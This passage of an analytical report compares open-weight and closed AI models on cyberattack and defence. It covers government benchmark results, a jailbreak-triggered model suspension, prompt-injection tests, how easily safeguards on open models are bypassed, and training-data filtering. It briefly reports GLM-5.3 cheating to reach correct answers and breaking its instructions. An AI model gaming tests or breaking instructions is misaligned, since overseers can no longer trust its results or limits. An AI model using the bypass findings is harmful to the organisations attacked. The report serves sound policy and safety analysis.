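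The signatories wanted a closed model back, so they were not endorsing open weights. Others, however, saw the episode as a case for open weights. Snyk found developers using it to argue for models that no outsider can cut off. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, linked the suspension to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai was then releasing and whose weights appeared the next day.

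On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic was then still coordinating with the government about Mythos access for its other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic had already chosen these partners as trustworthy, but they had lost the model on the same evening as everyone else.

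Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique behind the order in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Stamos had warned that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. His warning was partly right, because Anthropic satisfied the government by blocking what it had itself described as routine defensive work. In a second post, in July, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and called for broad access for defenders as fast as possible.

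In response, Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack and how easily it can be found. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored at or near 0. An agreed scale might make another blanket shutdown less likely, but it would not bind a government that saw the risk differently.

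### What enrolling in advance solves

Verified access is, in principle, a good answer to refusals. A company that enrols today can use a Mythos model for incident response with guardrails that Anthropic has loosened for that purpose. This greatly weakens Sundaram's complaint for any company that plans ahead, and Akamai, with its Glasswing access, was better placed to do so than almost anyone. But nobody has published how often approved users still meet refusals during real incidents, so it is unclear how much of the problem these schemes remove.

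The schemes do not solve the confidentiality problem, and their usual terms make it worse by requiring the developer to keep some of the evidence. An exemption from retention, or Anthropic's planned storage option, limits what the developer keeps, but the evidence still leaves the defender's network. Organisations that are not allowed to send such evidence out still need a local model.

Enrolled teams can still lose access. Enrolment gives no protection against a government order, as the Glasswing partners found, and it adds another risk, because the developer can end the arrangement if it suspects misuse. But the June order covered two models from one company, so a team that also had approval from OpenAI, or had tested its procedures on Opus 4.8, could have carried on with a somewhat weaker tool. Snyk recommends this kind of redundancy. The backup does not have to be an open model, although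 a downloaded copy is the only kind that no provider can withdraw.

Other organisations will not have enrolled when an attack comes, just as Hugging Face had not enrolled with OpenAI. They are probably the majority, and few of them will own a server that can run GLM-5.2. But both they and the intruder can rent the model from a hosting company within minutes, without proving who they are or what they want it for.

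## Controlled tests: how capable are open models in attack and defence?

An incident responder and an intruder who rent GLM-5.2 from the same host get the same model, but it may be better at one job than the other. Government laboratories have measured the attack skills of open models in some detail. Evidence about defence is scarcer, and much of it comes from companies that tested their own products.

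### The British study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills on 17 July 2026, a day after Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

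The institute measures the capability lag by testing an open model, finding the earlier closed model with the most similar results, and counting the months between their releases. It did this for GLM-5.2 and for V4-Pro, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, using short tasks and a long simulated attack.

Each short task requires a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw, breaking weak encryption or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Of the 70 tasks, 18 suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert. The models had five attempts at each task. Overall and at each of the four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. However, eight tasks are too few to say much about the expert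 level. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills in sequence. The Last Ones, the range in this comparison, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

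The lag may be longer on the range because small differences in reliability build up over a long attack. For example, a hypothetical model with a 98% chance of completing each step would finish all 32 steps 52% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would finish only 19% of the time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests instead that open models sometimes generalise less well than their strong scores imply. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI leaves open whether it lacked a skill it needed there or could not sustain a long plan. AISI also gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

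The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Low prices matter most to people who can profit from many attempts. An attacker could run V4-Pro against about 70 networks for the price of one run with Opus, and one success might cover the cost of all of them. A responder with one set of logs gains less, but can have the model read them several times and compare the answers.

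The study probably understates the open models' abilities slightly, because the institute did not tune its set-up to get their best performance. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February or earlier, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that the institute had seen. The institute warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

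### GLM-5.2 on the American tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, arrived at a similar figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which again makes the lag about four months. Stronger closed models were already on the market, however, and they scored much higher:

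| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

ExploitBench consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it does not have to find the flaw, and then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The test's 16 milestones range from making V8 run the faulty code, through crashing it, to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever the attacker wants. GLM-5.2's score means that it reached about a fifth of the milestones, not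 that it gained control of a fifth of the targets.

To combine tests of different difficulty, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for examinations. It estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. In the units of its charts, the chance that a model solves a task is

1 / (1 + 10^((D − C)/400))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds, or a 91% chance, on the same task. Two models with the same rating can have different strengths, so GLM-5.2 may not match Opus 4.6 at every kind of security work.

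The rating may also overstate GLM-5.2's ability. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public, and a developer can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. On PortBench, a private software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6. The agency also judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which would make the general lag six months rather than four. These results do not prove that GLM-5.2 was trained on the hacking tests, because a model can be better at one subject than another.

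For a defender, the comparison unfairly favours the closed models. CAISI tested them with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full skill. Ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on, and may get a refusal or an older model's answer when they ask for help with security work. An unapproved responder could therefore find GLM-5.2 more useful than a closed model that scores twice as high.

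### Kimi K3: part of an exploit, part of a network

Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. In between, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together, and they reported the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average ExploitBench score of the leading US models without naming them.

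| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests but far worse than the closed models. It did not produce a full exploit for any of the 41 V8 flaws, which is unlikely to be bad luck. If it could fully exploit even 7% of such flaws, it would have had only about a one-in-twenty chance of failing on all of them. But V8 is among the best-protected programs in common use, so Kimi K3 might still succeed against a neglected company server.

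The lower milestones are also more useful to defenders than to attackers. A software maker can often confirm that a reported flaw is real by making the program crash, while an intruder usually needs control of the machine. So in mid-2026 the best open models could do a useful part of a defender's work on flaws like these but could not finish an attacker's. This favours the alliance's argument, although a skilled attacker could complete a partial exploit without the model's help.

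The range results are more worrying. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, but in one of its ten runs it completed the whole attack. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. With only ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best closed models had completed the attack in six or seven runs out of ten.

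TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half the work. The range is also easier to attack than a real network in some respects, because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders included a route for the attacker to find.

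The length of the lag depends heavily on the milestone. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, as the British institute reported in April, and Kimi K3 did it in July, so the lag measured by first success was about three months. Kimi K3 still had not matched the closed models' reliability in July, so the lag by that standard was longer. An attacker with hundreds of targets may care more about the first success, while a company that wants an agent to do a job properly every time cares more about reliability.

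Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, saw a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches, whereas GLM-5.2 had often stalled after an early stage and solved nothing in the same suite. On FrontierCyber, a harder set of challenges, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

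### GLM-5.3 and the second half of 2026

Within weeks, the best open model at hacking was again a new one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was in use by late August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that a CAISI assessment published on 17 September found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who published the analysis for Anthropic, say that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. They do not say in that comparison that the two models are equally good at it. If they are right about GLM-5.3, it can do what Kimi K3 failed to do in July.

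Anthropic sells closed models and has a reason to stress what open ones can do, but other testers also saw a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploit code. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the model succeeded in some of Irregular's multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions. Breaking instructions is a problem for defenders too, since an agent with access to a company's logs and passwords has to stay within its limits.

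Epoch AI, a research group, combines several security tests into an index. Using this index, Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is longer than the four months that both governments' tests found for GLM-5.2, but the difference does not prove that the lag grew, because Epoch used a different set of tests.

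Closed models meanwhile moved much further ahead in absolute terms. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest range in every run they completed. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and its builders did not plant a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research department's main administrator. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes how they designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

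GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months building the range and had expected it to last much longer.

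The models had advantages that a criminal might not have. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, a badly configured router gave the models easier access to inner systems than the institute had intended, and nobody responded to alarms. The lack of response may matter a great deal, because a company that notices an intruder and reacts may still stop even a highly capable model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a perfect average score on simulated network attacks, but was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%) and did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

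The institute has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the gap between them and the best open model on this range is unknown. If open models stayed at most 7 months behind, one that could solve Zero Energy would appear by about June 2027. The institute's warning about the April jumps also applies to this projection.

Older tests cannot show how far behind open models are either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer measure improvement. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn against tracking the gap over several years with one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period in which it was made. An open model that caught up on ExploitBench next spring might still be far behind on attacks like the one on Zero Energy.

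### How long is the lag?

On 3 December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how far open-weight models generally lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. He used an index that covers many kinds of work, so his figures do not measure security skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates another lag from METR's data on the length of the tasks, mainly in software, that models can complete.

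| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Combined hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Combined security index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, mainly in software | Open models generally | About 4.4 months |
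| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

For security work, 4 to 7 months is a fair summary. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data, so the general figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a poor guide to its hacking skills.

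A model's lag behind closed models is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. The lag of the best open model grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better one, and an organisation that never updates keeps falling further behind even after that. A hospital that stored GLM-5.2 in June would have had a model about four months behind, since closed models had reached its level in February. By early December, the same copy would have been about ten months behind.

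Some defenders face a longer lag because the law, a contract or their own choice rules out Chinese models. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. Its developer, Amazon, joined the alliance in August.

All these measurements start from a closed model's release date, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face intrusion to a model that nobody outside the company could use, so open models can lag the strongest existing model by more time than any figure in the table shows.

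### Evidence on defence

None of these government tests includes investigating an intrusion, but a few of their results are still relevant to defence because attackers and defenders share many skills. The British short tasks include reverse engineering, which a responder needs to find out what malware does. GLM-5.2's result on these tasks suggests that it can analyse malware about as well as the best closed models of early 2026, although the published comparison does not give separate scores for each skill.

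The government test closest to patching is CAISI's run of SWE-Bench Verified, in which models must fix reported bugs in real software projects. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, and the closed models scored 81% to 89.6%. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2, so an open model may lose less ground in repair than in attack. But most of the bugs in SWE-Bench are not security flaws, and the gap on the private PortBench test was much wider than on SWE-Bench. Scores also tend to be closer together on easier and older tests, so the narrow gap on SWE-Bench may be due more to the test than to the nature of repair work.

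A responder also needs a model that resists hostile instructions, because an intruder can leave them in a log or a file for the defender's AI agent to obey. CAISI tested this by planting such instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried took control of GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. CAISI did not test attack logs, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the model on hostile material.

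Companies have published more direct claims about defence. Nvidia says in its August post on the alliance that CrowdStrike is adapting Nemotron Nano, a small open model, and that the model wrote investigation queries with 96% accuracy in CrowdStrike's own tests. CrowdStrike had already reported the same figure for a larger model, Llama Nemotron Super, so Nvidia may be repeating that result rather than reporting a new one.

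CrowdStrike's work on triage is more relevant to the alliance's argument because triage was the step that failed at Hugging Face. Nvidia reports that a specialised version of Nemotron Nano sorted alerts better than much larger models. CrowdStrike also calibrated the model's confidence. If a calibrated model rates 100 alerts as 90% likely to be real attacks, about 90 of them should be. The team can choose to wake someone for any alert above, say, 70%, and estimate how many false alarms that will cause. Nvidia does not give the scores in its post, and CrowdStrike sells the service that would use the model.

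Cisco, another alliance member, has released two small models called Antares that help programmers find where a known vulnerability occurs in their code. This is useful after someone announces a flaw in a popular component and thousands of companies have to check whether they use it. It is a more modest job than discovering an unknown flaw, and Nvidia's description of the models includes no test results. Nvidia also describes a project with CrowdStrike in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other in a copy of Nvidia's computing infrastructure, but the companies give no scores in that account either.

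These projects suggest that small open models can be good enough for frequent, narrow jobs, but the companies chose the tests and have products to sell. A persuasive independent test would give several open and closed models the logs of a past intrusion, then count the stolen passwords each one missed and the innocent events it wrongly flagged. It would test the closed models with their normal guardrails and again with verified access. The best evidence so far that an open model can handle the whole job is Hugging Face's own experience with GLM-5.2.

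There is some reason for optimism about using open models for log analysis. Open models fall furthest behind closed ones on long chains of action, where one failure can end the attempt, but log analysis is easier to divide. A team can have the model read a few hundred entries at a time, check the results against the original records, and repeat any part that looks wrong. Mozilla estimates that both open and closed models can handle software tasks that take less than eight hours, and that closed models have an advantage on longer ones.

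### What it takes to run one

Memory is the main requirement for running a large open model. The compact FP8 version of GLM-5.2 stores each of its 753 billion parameters in one byte, so the weights need about 753 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 processor has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill more than five. In practice a company needs a server with eight, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. CAISI ran this version on rented H200s and two newer kinds of Nvidia processor.

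Suppose an H200 costs $3 an hour to rent. A server with eight of them would cost $24 an hour, or about $1,700 for a three-day emergency and $210,000 for a full year. The hosts that Willison found in June charged about $1.40 per million input tokens, so a company would have to process about 17 million tokens an hour before renting the server became cheaper than paying by the token. Few security teams do that outside an emergency. A company that keeps a large model running all year is therefore mostly paying for privacy and independence.

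A company can reduce the bill by storing the weights and renting processors only when it needs them. The evidence then goes to a cloud provider, but not to an AI developer or a model host, and many companies already keep their logs with a cloud provider. This plan works only if processors are available when the company needs them. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that even Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

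Keeping up with the best open models also means buying more hardware. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2. At one byte each, its weights would fill 20 H200s, and at half a byte they would fill ten. A company that bought an eight-processor server for GLM-5.2 would have to buy at least one more to switch to Kimi K3. Moonshot's licence also places commercial obligations on companies that sell the model as a service. Such obligations are unusual for open-weight models and may discourage some hosts from offering Kimi K3.

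Small specialised models run on much cheaper equipment. A company that wants only triage or query writing can use one such as Nemotron Nano and keep the large model for emergencies.

Someone also has to operate the model. To do so, CAISI's staff downloaded the weights, set up the servers, chose the recommended settings, and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that neither a mistake nor the compact storage format had made the model worse. On mathematics tests, the scores were 5% to 10% lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai. A badly configured model still gives fluent answers, so a responder might not notice that it was underperforming. A defender needs at least one person who is available at weekends and can install the model and test it on an old incident with a known answer. A large bank can probably spare such a person, but a small hospital is more likely to depend on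 a security firm.

### Falling behind or gaining time

A defender who has only open models is 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, or more if she has not updated. She is not behind an opportunist who downloaded the same model, but she is at a disadvantage against someone with a stolen account for a newer closed model. One generation can make a big difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. The Linux Foundation demands that defenders have models of "equivalent capability" to attackers', and today's open models meet that demand only against attackers who also rely on open models.

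The same months are an advantage for a defender with access to the best closed models. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. This time is L in the exposure formula from the theory of disclosure. Project Glasswing is the main example of defenders using it. Fasano and colleagues write that the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived, though this figure doesn't show how many repairs were installed.

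A shorter lag therefore helps defenders who depend on open models but hurts those using a head start to repair their software. Many organisations are in both positions. For example, a hospital may run GLM-5.2 to read its logs while it waits for patches from its equipment makers, who have Mythos.

A security fix can help attackers before it reaches users. Firefox is open source, so a fix can be visible in its public code before the next version ships. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. A head start of several months does not close this gap, which reopens whenever Mozilla publishes a fix before shipping it.

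## Controlled tests: do safeguards on open models hold?

GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, so it matters whether it will write them for anyone who asks. In its launch post, Nvidia proposed managing the risk of misuse by pairing openness with strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious use, rigorous evaluation and rapid repair.

The alliance's main example fits badly with the call for strong safeguards. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because it did work that closed models had refused. If GLM-5.2 had had guardrails strong enough to stop intruders, it might have refused Hugging Face too. Hugging Face was running the model itself, so it could then have loosened the guardrails, but an intruder with a copy of the model could have done the same.

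### Which guardrails survive a download

AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans depend on controlling access to the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can never again apply these safeguards to every user, and it cannot fix the copies people already have. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse requests, and AISI writes that people can often reverse this training easily.

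Nvidia's "clear rules against malicious misuse" would do little to stop someone with a private copy of a model. A licence can forbid hacking, but criminals who ignore hacking laws will ignore it too, and the developer can't enforce it without finding whoever broke it.

Rules and safeguards could achieve more at the companies that rent out open models. Most people who want to use GLM-5.2 don't own a suitable server, so they need a host, which can screen their requests and close their accounts much as the developer of a closed model can. Fireworks AI, a partner in the alliance, is one such host. Another partner, Mistral, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could put it in front of any open model. However, attackers can avoid these safeguards by finding one host that doesn't use them or by running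 the model on their own servers.

### What happened when testers asked

SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, the comparison model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web does not give the number of tasks, so it is hard to tell how strongly the result rules out occasional refusals by GLM-5.2.

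CAISI's results were more mixed. It wrote 30 requests for help with tasks such as planning attacks, writing exploits and evading security software, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, without an openly malicious purpose. The model had up to 300 turns per task and never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept all ten about 6% of the time. But other open models behaved similarly. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated network.

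The two results for GLM-5.2 are compatible if the model reacts mainly to a stated purpose. An attacker can leave his purpose out, so this guardrail mostly stops people who say they intend to commit a crime. It also hinders few defenders, which is why the model suited Hugging Face.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's short hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Most of the refusals were in reverse engineering, which incident responders also need, so the guardrail slightly hindered both defenders and attackers.

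All of these tests probably understate how much help an attacker could get. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and describes its results as a lower bound on misuse.

### A second attempt with GLM-5.3

Z.ai made more effort to safeguard its next model. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai designed these safeguards to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised testing. The company can enforce the screening and monitoring only on its own service. It acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

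In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Even at the lowest rate, someone who made three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic chose the techniques and sells the models that did better, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gap. The test also does not show that Claude resists every technique, since Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June. But the result for GLM-5.3 fits what government testers found with earlier open models. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do, though they accept that its skills can also help defenders.

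### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the ability to carry them out. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker who gets past a refusal then gains little, because he still has to teach the model the missing skill, which takes suitable data, computing power and expertise.

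*Tamper resistance* is a safeguard's ability to survive attempts to undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured it in models whose training data had been filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training, and the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,000 long books. They resisted tampering better than models with other safeguards in all cases but one. Attacks on a model's internal calculations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not in a version of the test where the model had to complete the text. Combining filtering with other safeguards gave stronger protection than filtering alone.

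The researchers also trained the models further on harmless text, because adapting a model for an innocent purpose can accidentally break its safeguards. This training weakened the rival safeguards but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biological questions. That is useful for open models, which companies such as CrowdStrike download in order to adapt.

Ten thousand steps would probably deter most opportunists, but not a well-funded group that badly wanted the skill. A filtered model may also be able to follow a manual on the missing subject if an attacker supplies one, and an agent with internet access may find the manual itself.

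These results may not carry over to hacking. A developer can identify much of the dangerous material in biology by its subject, and a model can program well without it. But hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. Training a model on how programs manage memory also teaches it much of what it needs to exploit a memory error, and a developer cannot filter out that material without ruining the model's ability to program.

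### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, by filtering what the model was trained on. It had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

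To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, while the software's usual protections stayed on. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Moonshot gave the same test to a version that it had trained without the cuts. Constantin reports these scores:

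| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed. But they removed only about a sixth of the 57.2-percentage-point lead it would otherwise have had over its predecessor. Maier calls the reduction modest, and 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

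An attacker could also recover some of the lost performance by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the scores would imply that the unfiltered version succeeded on 54% of single attempts and the released one on 43%. With six attempts instead of three, they would solve 99% and 96% of the tasks, and the gap would shrink from 9.5 points to less than three. This calculation probably overstates how much repetition helps, because real tasks differ in difficulty and a filtered model may never solve some of them.

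Moonshot's test seems easier than ExploitBench. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but produced no full exploit for any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. The 81% therefore does not mean K3.1 Pro can break into four out of five well-defended programs.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a narrower aim than eliminating the model's hacking ability. Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

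For many attackers, V4.1-Flash is a better baseline for the added risk than a closed model. If a closed model's guardrails keep an opportunist from using its hacking abilities, a weaker open model can still give him something new. He could, however, use V4.1-Flash as freely as K3.1 Pro. By this standard the cuts helped, because the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have been stronger than V4.1-Flash on the test, while the released version was slightly weaker.

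Papadatos, who works at SaferAI, would presumably want much deeper cuts. He told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that Delangue was overstating the case in claiming that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. He argued that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Better open tools for defenders would therefore answer his objection only if hospitals could put them to use quickly.

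### Does filtering weaken defenders too?

Filtering is harder to undo than trained refusals, so it affects defenders and attackers alike. If it removes only the ability to finish an exploit, defenders lose little. But if a model's training data contains none of the commands used to steal passwords, the model may mistake them for routine maintenance when they appear in a log. That would weaken the ability that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face.

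Moonshot's figures do not show which of these happened. To solve a task in its test, the model had to understand a flaw and then turn it into a working exploit, and a single score covers both. If the filtered model failed because it understood fewer flaws, defenders have lost an ability they need. Moonshot itself argues that open weights help organisations inspect old software that seldom gets a security review. Such inspection consists largely of finding and understanding flaws.

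The filtered model still programs well. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 and its predecessor about 56. These results suggest that filtering did not severely damage general programming ability, which includes much of what is needed to write a patch. But Moonshot did not report the unfiltered version's scores on these tests, so filtering may have caused some loss.

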